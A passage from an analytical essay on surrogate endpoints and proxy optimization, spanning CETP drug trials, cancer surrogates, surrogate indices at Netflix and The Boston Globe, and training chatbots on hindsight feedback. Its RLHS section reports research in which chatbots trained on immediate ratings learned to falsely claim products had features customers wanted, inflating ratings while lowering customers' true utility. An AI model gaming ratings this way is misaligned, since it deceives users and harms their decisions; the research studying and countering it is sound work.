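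*High-Density Lipoprotein* objects that such side effects would have to be implausibly large. They would have to cancel the 25% fall in mortality expected from lower LDL and the 75% fall expected from higher HDL, then cause the 25% rise that it says occurred, for a total of 125%. (The 25% rise was in cardiovascular events, not deaths.) But if HDL isn't a cause, there is no 75% benefit to cancel, and the total drops to 50%, which is much less far-fetched.

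#### Would causal knowledge have told the drugs apart?

Genetic evidence is the closest alternative to testing a mediator in a drug trial. People inherit gene variants largely by chance, so comparing those who have a variant with those who don't resembles a lifelong randomized experiment. For CETP, this evidence looked encouraging. *Obicetrapib*, a review named after a newer CETP inhibitor, traces the idea for these drugs to the 1990 discovery that people with inherited CETP deficiency had very high HDL and less coronary disease. In later studies, two common variants that reduce CETP function were associated with fewer cardiovascular events and deaths.

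Genetic evidence from CETP variants could not have predicted torcetrapib's failure, for two reasons. First, a variant that reduces CETP function shows the effect of having less working CETP, not the effects specific to one drug, such as torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone. Second, CETP affects both HDL and LDL, so fewer heart attacks among people with the variant can't show which of the two matters.

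Someone who knew that LDL is a cause of heart disease and HDL probably isn't would have correctly predicted that statins would help and dalcetrapib wouldn't. But they would also have wrongly predicted a benefit from torcetrapib, because it lowers LDL as statins do.

Artery-wall thickness, a measurement closer to the outcome, gave a better warning. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* reports that researchers in the RADIANCE 1 trial followed 900 people with inherited high cholesterol for two years, using ultrasound to measure the thickness of artery walls in the neck, where the disease itself can be seen. Torcetrapib raised HDL by 52% and lowered LDL by 21%, but it made no significant difference to the main measure of thickness, and the wall of the common carotid artery thickened more with the drug. RADIANCE 2, with 752 patients, also found no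 significant benefit.

Even so, measuring artery walls could not have revealed all of the harm. *Dysfunctional High-Density Lipoproteins in Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* reports that in ILLUMINATE, 49 patients on the drug died from cardiovascular causes, against 35 in the control group, and 40 died from other causes, against 20. More than half of the excess deaths were therefore unrelated to the disease that the surrogate tracked.

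### Cancer surrogates across many trials

Famous failures are a biased sample, and cancer research offers a broader one. The target outcome is usually overall survival, the time until a patient dies of any cause. Common surrogates are the response rate (the share of patients whose tumours shrink), progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) and, after treatment meant to cure, disease-free survival (the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies). Some regulators approve drugs based on these surrogates and ask for survival data later.

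To test a surrogate across trials, researchers treat each trial as one data point and measure how closely a treatment's effect on the surrogate correlates with its effect on survival. Germany's health-technology institute, IQWiG, counts a correlation of 0.85 or more as strong and 0.7 or less as weak. *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* adopts the same thresholds. Effects on the surrogate account for about half of the variation in survival effects at a correlation of 0.7, and 72% at 0.85.

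*Overall Survival Benefits of Cancer Drugs Approved in China*, published in 2022, uses the same thresholds. It covers approvals from 2005 to 2020 and looks up the published correlations for 73 approved uses of drugs that had no documented survival benefit:

| Correlation between surrogate and survival | All 73 uses | The 34 uses with a documented lack of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| High (0.85 or more) | 10 | 6 |
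| Medium (0.7 to 0.85) | 7 | 5 |
| Low (0.7 or less) | 21 | 12 |
| No published study | 35 | 11 |

Of the 38 uses with a published correlation between the surrogate and survival, 26% had a high correlation and 55% had a low one. Nearly half of all the uses had no published correlation. These proportions probably make cancer surrogates look worse than they are, because the table leaves out every use with a proven survival benefit. In the six uses in the top right cell, the surrogate had a high correlation with survival, but the drug still showed no survival benefit. The trials may have missed a small benefit, but these cases are also consistent with a correlation across past drugs sometimes failing to hold for a new one.

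The same kind of surrogate can predict survival well in one setting and poorly in another. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials* analyses 15,071 lung-cancer patients from 60 trials. When chemotherapy followed surgery, disease-free survival tracked overall survival closely, with a squared correlation of 0.83 among individual patients. *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy* reports that, with chemotherapy and targeted drugs, the effect on tumour shrinkage often predicts the effect on progression-free survival well, but both usually predict the effect on overall survival only weakly or moderately.

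The difference is probably due to how much can happen after the measurement. For a patient whom surgery might have cured, a relapse often decides the outcome. A patient with advanced cancer may live for a long time after the tumour grows, and later treatments or lasting side effects can change the outcome.

This evidence falls between two grades because each survival trial tests an optimized drug against the real outcome, while the correlations test only prediction. The correlations describe the drugs that happened to reach a trial, so they don't show what would happen if a company always picked the drug with the largest effect on the surrogate.

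### Training a chatbot on consequences instead of first impressions

Developers can also measure further along the causal chain when training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model usually learns from ratings that people give right after reading an answer. But much of an answer's value comes later. The answer changes what the user believes, the belief leads to a decision, and the decision has consequences. An immediate rating reflects the consequences the user *expects*, so a model can raise its ratings by making users too optimistic.

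Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore moved the rating to the end of the chain. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works as follows:

1. A user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
2. A second language model, the simulator, generates what happens next.
3. A rater who knows this outcome judges the conversation.
4. The developers train the chatbot on these judgements.

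In the paper's notation, *z* is the user's state of mind after the conversation, *s* is the state of the world and *EU* is the user's expected utility. The immediate rating estimates the average of *EU*(*s*, *z*) over the states that the user *believes* are likely, and the chatbot can influence those beliefs. The hindsight rating averages over the states that are likely according to the simulator. If the developers keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, the chatbot can't use it to make the simulator's predictions too optimistic, and the conversation should affect the rating only through what the user decides to do.

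#### What the experiments found

Liang and colleagues tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In the shopping task, a customer is choosing among three products and needs one with a certain feature. The chatbot can see a table of features that the customer can't. Buying nothing gives a true utility of 0, and buying a product without the feature gives −1. Buying one with the feature gives the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid, so the best choice scores 1. A large model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both the customer and the simulator, and provided 10,000 training comparisons per task.

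The results below are for a small chatbot, Llama-2-7B, in the shopping task. Of the two training methods, PPO keeps generating new answers and scoring them with a reward model, while DPO learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Training signal | Method | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Immediate rating | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
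| Hindsight rating | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight rating | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight rating, small simulator | PPO | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training the chatbot on immediate ratings raised customers' ratings but lowered their true utility, and they would have done better to buy nothing. Training it on hindsight ratings raised true utility, which ended above zero, though still far below 1.

A follow-up by the same group, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), measured how often chatbots from the RLHS experiments claimed that a product had the feature the customer wanted. During training on immediate ratings, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the chatbot's table did not specify the feature, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the table showed that the product lacked it. Tests of the model's beliefs suggest that it had largely stopped reporting the facts rather than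 become confused about them.

In the RLHS human study, 200 people each talked to one of two versions of a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight feedback. They chose whether to buy a product and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated the service again. The first ratings were almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the immediate-rating version and 3.69 for the hindsight version. The second ratings were 2.65 and 3.71, respectively. Average true utility was −0.16 for the immediate-rating version and 0.43 for the hindsight version. Regret, measured by whether buyers would return the product, was 64% for the immediate-rating version and 23% for the hindsight version.

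The participants were real, but their purchases were imaginary and the study took about five minutes. They learned the outcome from a message on the screen rather than from months of watching the television. Both the training results and the human study therefore belong to the second grade, in which optimization is checked against a simulated or short-run outcome.

#### A gap that hindsight left open

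A customer with hindsight learns about the product they bought, but not about the ones they passed over. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, and there was no information about the racks on a third, at $584. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that the $584 model had adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot described only the $950 model and called it the only one that met the requirement. The customer bought it, for a true utility of 770/950, or 0.81.

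The customer could be happy with this purchase because the simulated outcome would not reveal the cheaper dishwasher. Showing raters all the facts, which the paper calls oracle hindsight, would fix this. That is easy in a simulated shop, but real customers rarely learn how their other options would have turned out.

#### How much depends on the simulator

The small simulator in the last row of the table was the chatbot's own underlying model. It predicted outcomes less accurately than the large one, but true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. This is encouraging, although the task is easy to simulate because checking whether a television has a certain resolution only requires looking at a table.

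There is also a theoretical guarantee. If future rewards lose value by a factor γ per step and always lie between *r*<sub>min</sub> and *r*<sub>max</sub>, stopping the simulation after *N* steps changes the measured difference between two chatbots by at most

γ<sup>*N*+1</sup>(*r*<sub>max</sub> − *r*<sub>min</sub>)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. But the guarantee only covers the error from stopping too early. If the simulator predicts the consequences of an action incorrectly, running it longer doesn't help.

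Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator are harmless in one respect, because the chatbot has no incentive to distort them. That seems right, but the chatbot can still gain from existing errors. Suppose a simulator overestimates the benefits of a useless dietary supplement. A chatbot that persuades people to buy it will get good hindsight ratings, and training will reinforce the advice. Keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt doesn't prevent this, because the advice affects the simulated outcome through the customer's decision.

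Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customers against 30 people in each of 10 scenarios. The model's preferred chatbot matched the majority's choice every time, and its actions matched 95% of the time. But with only ten scenarios, a model that agreed with the majority just 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching all ten choices.

The match may also be much worse in other tasks. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested language models that played students with a particular misconception. Feedback aimed at that misconception changed their answers barely more than feedback aimed at a different one. After almost any feedback, the models dropped the misconception and solved the problem from scratch. Training a tutoring system on such students would therefore do little to teach it which explanations to give.

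#### Other work since 2025

Several other projects train on simulated consequences. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates the turns likely to follow a reply, then rewards the reply based on a score for the whole conversation. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) combines a score for each reply with a score for a whole five-turn conversation, and does best on the five-turn score for both of its simulated users, a child and an expert. Language models play the users and supply both scores in that experiment, so it too reaches only the second grade.

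In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), one language model predicts the results of proposed machine-learning experiments, and its predictions serve as the reward for a second model that makes the proposals. The method then actually runs a few of the top-rated proposals and gives the results to the predictor. Checking these proposals is sensible because overestimates are most likely to collect among them, but it is possible only because the experiments finish quickly.

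Many of the outcomes that people care about take months or longer to appear. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. Simulating that loss would require knowing how a year of AI assistance affects a doctor's skills. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes asking real users to judge an answer again after they have acted on it. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models that serve users' well-being, notes that developers seldom measure longer-term outcomes and find them hard to turn into frequent training signals. All three papers offer arguments about outcomes months away, but none tests a training method on them.

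### What separated the mediators that held

Statins and anacetrapib lower LDL by different means, and both reduced heart disease. HDL lacked such evidence, and the one drug in the comparison that raised HDL alone brought no benefit. Doctors began prescribing drugs to suppress extra heartbeats before anyone had shown that suppressing them saved lives. A reasonable requirement for a mediator is therefore that at least two unrelated ways of changing it have improved the target outcome.

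Torcetrapib shows why this isn't enough. In the earlier model, *Y* = *S* + *D*, the drug's effect on LDL was a real gain in *S*, but the harm from its direct effect, *D*, was larger. Chemists who select compounds by their effect on cholesterol see only *S*. Statins' direct harms turned out to be small compared with their benefits, but doctors learned this from outcome trials, which turned LDL from a plausible surrogate for statins into a proven one.

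The distance between the measurement and the outcome also matters. Disease-free survival after lung surgery, artery-wall thickness and hindsight ratings all come later in the causal chain than the signals they improve on, so an optimizer has fewer ways to improve these proxies without improving the outcome. But later measurements take longer to collect. The artery-wall trial took two years, and relapses can take longer to appear. RLHS avoids the wait by simulating the later steps, but it then depends on the simulator to correctly predict consequences that nobody has yet observed.

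## Combining several surrogates into one prediction

Torcetrapib lowered LDL, raised HDL and raised blood pressure. Cholesterol alone leaves out the rise in blood pressure, but using all three measurements requires deciding how much each one matters. A *surrogate index* combines several early measurements into one prediction of the target outcome, with weights estimated from past data. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *The Surrogate Index* and tested it on a job-training programme.

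### How the index works

The method uses the same two kinds of data as Yang and colleagues: an experiment whose target outcome is still years away, and historical data that include the outcome but needn't record any treatment. The analyst takes three steps:

1. Fit a model to the historical data that predicts the target outcome from the surrogates and people's background characteristics.
2. Use the model to predict the outcome of each person in the experiment.
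3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average prediction in the treatment group. The difference is the estimated long-run effect.

If the model is linear and chance decided who got the treatment, the estimate is a weighted sum:

estimated effect = γ<sub>1</sub>τ<sub>1</sub> + γ<sub>2</sub>τ<sub>2</sub> + …

Here τ<sub>1</sub> is the treatment's effect on the first surrogate and γ<sub>1</sub> is that surrogate's weight in the historical data. The prediction is the same quantity as Yang and colleagues' *Ỹ*, so the estimate is correct under the same surrogacy and comparability assumptions.

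Suppose a streaming service wants to know how a new home page will change monthly viewing hours a year from now. It uses two surrogates:

| Surrogate (all figures invented) | Weight | Effect of the new page | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles clicked | 0.5 | +4 | +2.0 |
| Episodes finished | 0.3 | −5 | −1.5 |
| Total | | | +0.5 |

With the same weight, clicks alone predicted a gain of 2 hours. A service that had recorded only clicks would probably have predicted more, because people who click more also finish more episodes, and a model without episodes includes some of their contribution in the weight on clicks. If each extra click goes with half an extra episode, that weight rises to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 and the prediction rises to 2.6 hours.

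The index can still have the wrong sign. If the page also irritates viewers, and this reduces viewing by 1 hour without affecting clicks or episodes, the true effect is −0.5 hours. Athey and colleagues show that when comparability holds and the leftover effect at given surrogate values is never larger than *c*, the index misses the true effect by at most *c*. Adding surrogates is one way to reduce *c*.

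### Why several surrogates can do better than one

An action often works through several channels. In an example from Athey and colleagues, an educational programme raises earnings by improving mathematics, language and social skills. Measuring all three skills could capture the effects on earnings that a mathematics test alone would miss.

Extra surrogates also make it harder for an action to look good by improving a single measure. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked often went on to buy, so clicks predicted purchases. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. They leave the website quickly, so an index that includes time on the site will rate the advertisement lower. Athey and colleagues similarly argue that "teaching to the test" is harder when there are several tests.

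The other benefit is that combining several noisy measurements of the right mediator reduces the underestimate that a single one produces. Suppose a course raises everyone's skill by 10 points, each point adds $100 to yearly earnings, and half the variation in exam scores is luck. A regression on one exam gives each point a weight of only $50, because a high score is partly good luck. The predicted gain is then $500, when the true gain is $1,000. With two such exams and independent errors, each point gets a weight of $33 and the predicted gain is $667. With ten, it is $909.

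### Six quarters in place of nine years

The job-training test used a randomized trial of GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 were in the control group. Over the next nine years (36 quarters), the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points.

Athey and colleagues set aside the long-run Riverside outcomes and tried to recover this figure from early data. They fitted the index to 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, without using data on who in those counties had been in the programme. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare payments in each early quarter. For comparison, they calculated a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue for nine years.

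| Quarters of early data | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) | Standard error of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| True effect over 36 quarters | 6.4 | 6.4 | |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so the naive estimate at six quarters was nearly double the true effect. The index came close because it scaled the early gains by how long such gains had lasted in the other counties. It was also close on earnings, predicting a rise of $239 a quarter when the true rise was $249.

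This success came partly from how the test was set up. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which alone contribute about 2 of the 6.4 points. The target was also fairly similar to the surrogates, since early employment was used to predict later employment.

More seriously, nobody could have known at the time that six quarters were enough. After one quarter, the index estimated an effect of 1.1 points, which was badly wrong despite a standard error of only 0.3. Athey and colleagues tested surrogacy by checking whether the programme still predicted employment among people with the same surrogate values. The remaining difference was 5.2 points with one quarter of surrogates and only 0.4 with six, but this test requires the nine-year outcomes. Without assuming surrogacy, the six-quarter data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

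Comparability failed a similar test. With six quarters of surrogates, people in Riverside had long-run employment about 1.1 points lower than similar people elsewhere. This did little harm to the estimate, probably because an error that is the same for treated and untreated people cancels out when the analyst subtracts one group's average from the other's, though an error that grows with the surrogates would not.

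Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a public library of indices that have matched long-run results in several studies. Evaluators of a new job programme would then have some justification for using the six-quarter index. This is sensible, but it limits the index to programmes like those in the library's studies.

### Nine development trials

One success in one programme is weak evidence of how often the method works. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested the method on nine randomized trials in Latin America, South Asia and East Africa. The treatments included cash transfers, deworming and psychotherapy, and the final outcomes were measured 5 to 20 years later.

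For each outcome, they first calculated the real long-run effect. They then removed the long-run data from the experiment, fitted an index to the control group and estimated the effect again. Using the same trial's control group as the historical data should make the two more comparable, because both come from the same place and period. They tried five ways of fitting the index, from a regression on the single most correlated surrogate to a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees.

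Every version underestimated the effects on average, by 0.049 to 0.069 standard deviations of the outcome. The average true effect was 0.105, so even the least biased version's estimates averaged little more than half the true size. Larger effects had larger errors, but in eight of the nine trials the estimates tended to rise with the true effects.

Bernard and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that the surrogates may have missed some of the ways in which a programme helped, and the missing benefits probably had the same sign as the measured ones. Deworming, for instance, might raise income through social skills as well as schooling. The second is that the predicted outcomes were bunched around the average. This explanation is weaker than it looks, because even a perfect index varies less than the outcomes it predicts, and its group averages are still right under surrogacy and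 comparability. Noise in the surrogates, as in the exam example, is another plausible cause.

The index's bias varied from case to case with a standard deviation of about 0.09, nearly as large as the average effect, so choosing between two programmes with similar predicted effects would often be a guess. The index would rank programmes correctly if it shrank every effect by the same fraction. Errors were larger on average for complex programmes than for simple ones (0.107 compared with 0.059), but there were only 16 treatments, so the difference could be due to chance.

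How well the index predicted individuals' outcomes had no clear relationship with how well it estimated treatment effects, even though the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.016 to 0.92. An index can predict outcomes well but estimate treatment effects badly, for example if it predicts income from facts about people that no programme changes.

Combining surrogates reduced the bias only slightly, from −0.059 for a regression on the single best surrogate to −0.049 for a regression on all of them. The standard errors were around 0.03, so the advantage could easily be smaller or larger. Adding background characteristics to these regressions made the bias worse, apparently because leaving them out had introduced an opposite error that partly cancelled it. Bernard and colleagues advise against relying on errors to cancel.

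### Two hundred tests at Netflix

Technology companies usually want a decision more than an exact estimate. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied 1,098 test arms from 200 experiments with Netflix's personalization algorithms. An arm is one version of the product that Netflix compares with the current one. The outcome to be predicted was a daily measure of user behaviour averaged over 63 days.

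Zhang and colleagues used an *autosurrogate*, an index built from early readings of the target metric itself. A linear model predicted each user's 63-day average from the readings on days 1 to 14. They fitted the model either to the same users' behaviour before the test or to data from a similar test, and both versions gave similar results.

The 95% agreement that Sigerson and colleagues cite comes from this study. It should be compared with the roughly 79% agreement that a rule that never found an effect would have achieved, since about 79% of the two-month results were statistically insignificant. The index was insignificant in about 86.5% of cases, so it must have disagreed with the two-month results in at least about 7.5% of cases, and the true agreement was probably a little below 95%.

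The results for launch decisions are more informative. The index identified 65% of the arms with a significant benefit at two months. Of the arms that a company would have launched based on the index, 79% had a significant benefit at two months, and none was significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a company could make up for the missed benefits by running about 50% more experiments, which two-week tests would easily allow.

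The results are weaker evidence about more distant outcomes, because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, and a slow loss of trust might take longer than two months to show.

### What people who run these experiments report

Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most thought that effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run. They also thought that reversals are overrepresented in published work because they make more interesting papers. Microsoft researchers, for example, could not find one experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. This standard can miss real reversals, because many long-run effects are too uncertain to be significant in either direction.

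Effects change in size more often than in sign. At Pinterest, a test of badges raised daily active users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. At the internet radio company Pandora, the effects of changing the amount of advertising could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Whether an effect shrinks or grows, the change can lead to a wrong decision when a company weighs users against revenue, even if the sign stays the same.

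Participants broadly agreed that a simple autosurrogate is hard to beat, but they mostly meant that it led to the same decisions, which is easier than estimating effects accurately. Managers want to know why an index moved, and they lose trust in one that nobody can explain. Autosurrogates do poorly when the target has no short version, as with monthly active users in a one-week test, or when the event is rare, as with travel bookings. They can also fail for new products and for changes that trade user engagement against revenue.

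The participants preferred to learn an index from past experiments rather than from ordinary behaviour. Ordinary behaviour is confounded, as with the newspaper's readers. For example, people with more free time use an app more both this week and next year. The resulting errors can be serious. When researchers compared the results of Pandora's 21-month experiment with estimates from several observational methods, including some with detailed controls, the estimates were often biased and some had the wrong sign. Those methods estimated the effect of advertising directly, but an observational index depends on the same kind of inference to get from surrogates to outcomes.

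Even so, two organizations with observational indices reported that effects on the index correlated highly with long-run effects. Learning the weights purely from experiments takes at least as many long experiments as there are surrogates, and many organizations have too few.

Companies often reserve long experiments for their most important changes, and they stop obviously bad changes early. The completed experiments therefore provide more evidence about whether predicted gains are real than about whether predicted losses are. There are also so few of them that a check of a surrogate index may lack the power to detect a serious fault.

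### Where early effects reversed

The participants said reversals are more likely with changes to the quality or relevance of content, aggressive attempts to make money from game players, and some pricing experiments. Of these, changes to content quality have the most published cases.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent is higher after a year |
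| Facebook removes quality terms from its ranking | Activity is up after one month (impressions by about 0.4%) | Activity is lower after two years |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time is down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovers by three months and ends up higher |

Someone relying on early activity would have rejected changes that later increased activity in the first and third cases, and approved a change that later reduced it in the second. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) explain in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that the formula ranking the Facebook group's posts had fewer quality terms, and that switching off the terms against clickbait and "ad farms" mattered most.

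An experiment that deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant suggests why this happens. Users worked harder to refine their searches, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. The extra searches at first were a sign of trouble, although anyone relying on a simple activity count would have taken them for success.

Sigerson and colleagues note that companies often keep adding features for everyone outside a long-running comparison group. If Facebook did so here, the group was compared with one product at one month and a different one at two years. A permanent change to a ranking formula also still affects what people see on day 700, so its whole effect could not pass through anything measured in the first month.

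### Would a quality signal have corrected the index?

For the Facebook change, the index had to include a surrogate that fell in the first month. Most activity metrics rose that month, so an index that combined them with positive weights would most likely have risen too, and adding more of them would probably not have helped.

One candidate is a quality score, which Cunningham and colleagues define as a score for an item that is the same for every viewer, such as a rating for spam, toxicity or usefulness. Many of their workshop participants had found that quality and predicted engagement were negatively related, so removing the quality terms would have raised activity while lowering the average quality of what people saw. If activity rose by 0.4 and quality fell by 1 (an invented figure), an index with a weight of 1 on activity would be negative for any quality weight above 0.4.

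That weight is hard to estimate. Heavy users may scroll further and see more poor content, which would make poor content look good for retention. The ranking formula also usually shows a low-quality post only if its predicted engagement is high, so the relationship between quality and engagement is different among the posts users see than among all posts. A long experiment that changed quality, such as the Facebook one, would be the most reliable way to estimate the weight.

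So a quality signal could have warned Facebook if the company had already learned from an earlier experiment how much quality matters. Otherwise, the sign of the index would have depended on a guess about how much weight to give quality. The signal would still have been useful, because it would have shown that activity and quality conflicted, which is a reason to run the experiment for longer.

User surveys are another possible signal, but they are noisy. At one platform, models' predictions of how people would answer questions about particular posts typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers. As in the exam example, a regression would give such a noisy signal too little weight, and the index could remain positive when the true effect was negative.

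### Learning weights from many weak experiments

Comparing past experiments avoids much of the confounding in ordinary behaviour but introduces another error. The analyst treats each experiment as one data point and checks whether those that raised a proxy more also raised the long-run outcome more. Because both effects are estimated from the same users, a treatment group that happens to contain more keen users raises both estimates. This *correlated measurement error* makes a proxy look better than it is whenever the proxy and the outcome are positively correlated among users. Provenzano avoided it by splitting customers into halves.

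Sigerson and colleagues describe what happens if you randomly reshuffle which users count as treated in the old experiments, so that every true effect is zero. The estimated effects on two metrics will still be strongly related across experiments if users who score high on one metric tend to score high on the other.

Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, give the size of the error. For experiments with *n* users each, split equally between two arms,

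covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + (4/*n*) × covariance among users.

Suppose that in a set of clickbait experiments, the changes that raise clicks most tend to lower purchases, and the true covariance between the two effects is −2. Users who click more also buy more, which adds an error of 6 to the observed covariance when each experiment has a million users. The analyst sees +4 and concludes that clicks are a good proxy. With 12 million users per experiment, the error falls to 0.5 and the observed covariance is −1.5, which has the correct sign. Running a thousand more experiments with a million users each wouldn't help, because they would only measure the misleading +4 more precisely.

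The error is also substantial in real data. Bibaut and colleagues calculated the slope between the effects on a short-term and a long-term metric across 96 comparisons at Netflix. With one million users sampled from each experiment, the slope was about 50% larger than with 15 million.

The main corrections work in different ways:

| Correction | What the analyst does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
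| Larger experiments | Puts more users in each test | Experiments compete for users |
| Subtraction | Estimates the covariance among users and subtracts its contribution | In its simplest form, assumes the same covariance in every experiment |
| Splitting | Measures the proxy on one random part of the users and the outcome on another | Needs more detailed data and makes each estimate noisier |
| Strongest experiments only | Drops experiments with small effects | Relies on unusual cases |
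| Limited information maximum likelihood | Uses the pattern of noise to find the underlying slope | Can be very wrong if actions have direct effects on the outcome |

In the Netflix data, subtraction reduced the typical bias by about 63%. It also works better when there are direct effects, provided these are unrelated to the effects on the surrogates. In that case, the weights are correct for the part of an action's effect that runs through the surrogates, but the index still omits the rest.

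In simulations based on the Zalando archive, Provenzano found that a correction that improves the estimates can make the ranking of proxies worse. The uncorrected method put two candidate proxies in the right order 81.7% of the time. Removing the shared error completely lowered this to between 64% and 73%, depending on the correction method, while a milder correction for noise in the proxy alone raised it to 85.4%.

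The reason is that the best proxies at Zalando also tended to have the most shared error. Suppose two proxies have true covariances with profit of 1.0 and 0.8, and shared error adds 1.0 to the first and 0.4 to the second. The observed gap is 0.8. A perfect correction shrinks it to the true 0.2, but the uncertainty from the limited number of experiments stays the same. The analyst would need 16 times as many experiments to rank the two proxies as reliably.

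In the clickbait example, the shared error pushes the estimate in the wrong direction, so removing it is clearly right. Which case applies depends on the company's own experiments. The case for correcting is also stronger when building an index than when picking one metric from a list, which is the task Provenzano's result covers. An index needs the actual size of each weight to trade a gain on one surrogate against a loss on another.

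Shared error can also make a proxy look better in testing than it is. When Provenzano chose treatments and measured their benefit on the same customers, the uncorrected method's apparent reward was 0.562. Measuring the benefit on different customers reduced it to 0.249.

Zhang and colleagues assume, in arguing for shorter tests, that the true effects of new experiments will be distributed like those of past ones. The job-training, development and Netflix studies all test prediction under roughly that condition, on ordinary programmes and product changes. None tests prediction for actions chosen because they raised the index.

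## What happens when a combined signal is optimized

Yang and colleagues chose actions for their effect on an index, then checked those choices against later revenue. Their experiments at *The Boston Globe* meet the top grade of evidence, but the optimization was mild. Evidence about strong optimization comes from language models, where researchers have combined several reward models and strongly optimized the combined signal, usually with a simulated ground truth.

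### Discounts at *The Boston Globe*

In August 2018, the newspaper tried to reduce cancellations by giving 806 of about 45,000 digital subscribers a discount from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. It chose the recipients at random, with a higher chance for people at higher predicted risk of cancelling.

Yang and colleagues predicted long-run revenue from surrogates measured over the first six months: what each subscriber paid, and how many articles they read in each of 20 sections of the website. They then searched for the discount-targeting policy with the highest predicted revenue. For revenue over three years, this policy gave the discount to 21% of subscribers.

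Three-year revenue was not yet known, so they repeated the exercise with 18-month revenue, which was complete by February 2020. They learned one policy from the index and another from realized revenue, and could compare the two without putting either into practice. Because the discounts were assigned at random, every kind of subscriber included some people with the discount and some without, and their actual payments show roughly what each policy would have earned.

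The index policy earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber than the policy learned on realized revenue, with a 95% interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two policies agreed on 72% of subscribers. The index policy beat the newspaper's existing practice of giving no discounts, as long as the surrogates covered more than the first month.

Policies that maximized early revenue, over any period from one to six months, did not detectably beat the existing practice, probably because six-month revenue includes the whole cost of the discount but only the start of its benefit. The discount costs the newspaper $15.52 within eight weeks for each person who would have stayed anyway, while a subscriber it persuades to stay may keep paying for years. The index adds an estimate of later revenue, based on what people still paying and reading in month six have usually brought in.

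Whether combining signals helped is less clear. Yang and colleagues also built the index from articles alone and from early revenue alone, and found that neither version differed detectably from the full index. The index may have beaten raw early revenue mostly because it converts early measurements into expected long-run revenue, which an index built on one kind of surrogate can also do.

#### How demanding the test was

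The optimizer only selected which subscribers would get a discount that was already in the experiment. This is the favourable case for the method, because the search could not find a new action. The result suggests that the index was good enough for targeting a familiar discount. It is little evidence of what would happen if the newspaper invented hundreds of offers and kept the one with the highest index.

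The test also had low statistical power. Yang and colleagues evaluated policies on a fifth of the data, which would contain only about 160 of the 806 discounted subscribers. Whether the interval rules out large losses, as they conclude, depends on what counts as large. A loss of $24 is about 4% of the $540 a subscriber pays at full price over 18 months, but more than half of the $40 per subscriber that the index policy was supposed to gain over three years.

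The 72% agreement may be only slightly above chance. The three-year policy gave the discount to 21% of subscribers, and if both 18-month policies did the same, they would agree on about 67% of subscribers even if they were unrelated. Low agreement does not necessarily mean much lost revenue, because the policies may differ mainly on subscribers for whom the discount makes little difference. The surrogates also include the first six months of revenue, a third of the 18-month period that the index had to predict.

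In July 2019, the newspaper ran a second experiment on about 95,000 subscribers. It used the learned policy, with some added randomness, to decide whom to treat. In total, 5,688 people received one of six treatments, which included a thank-you email, a gift card and four discounts. From this experiment, Yang and colleagues learned a new policy that gives about half of subscribers one of the two smallest discounts, sends a quarter the email and gives almost everyone else nothing.

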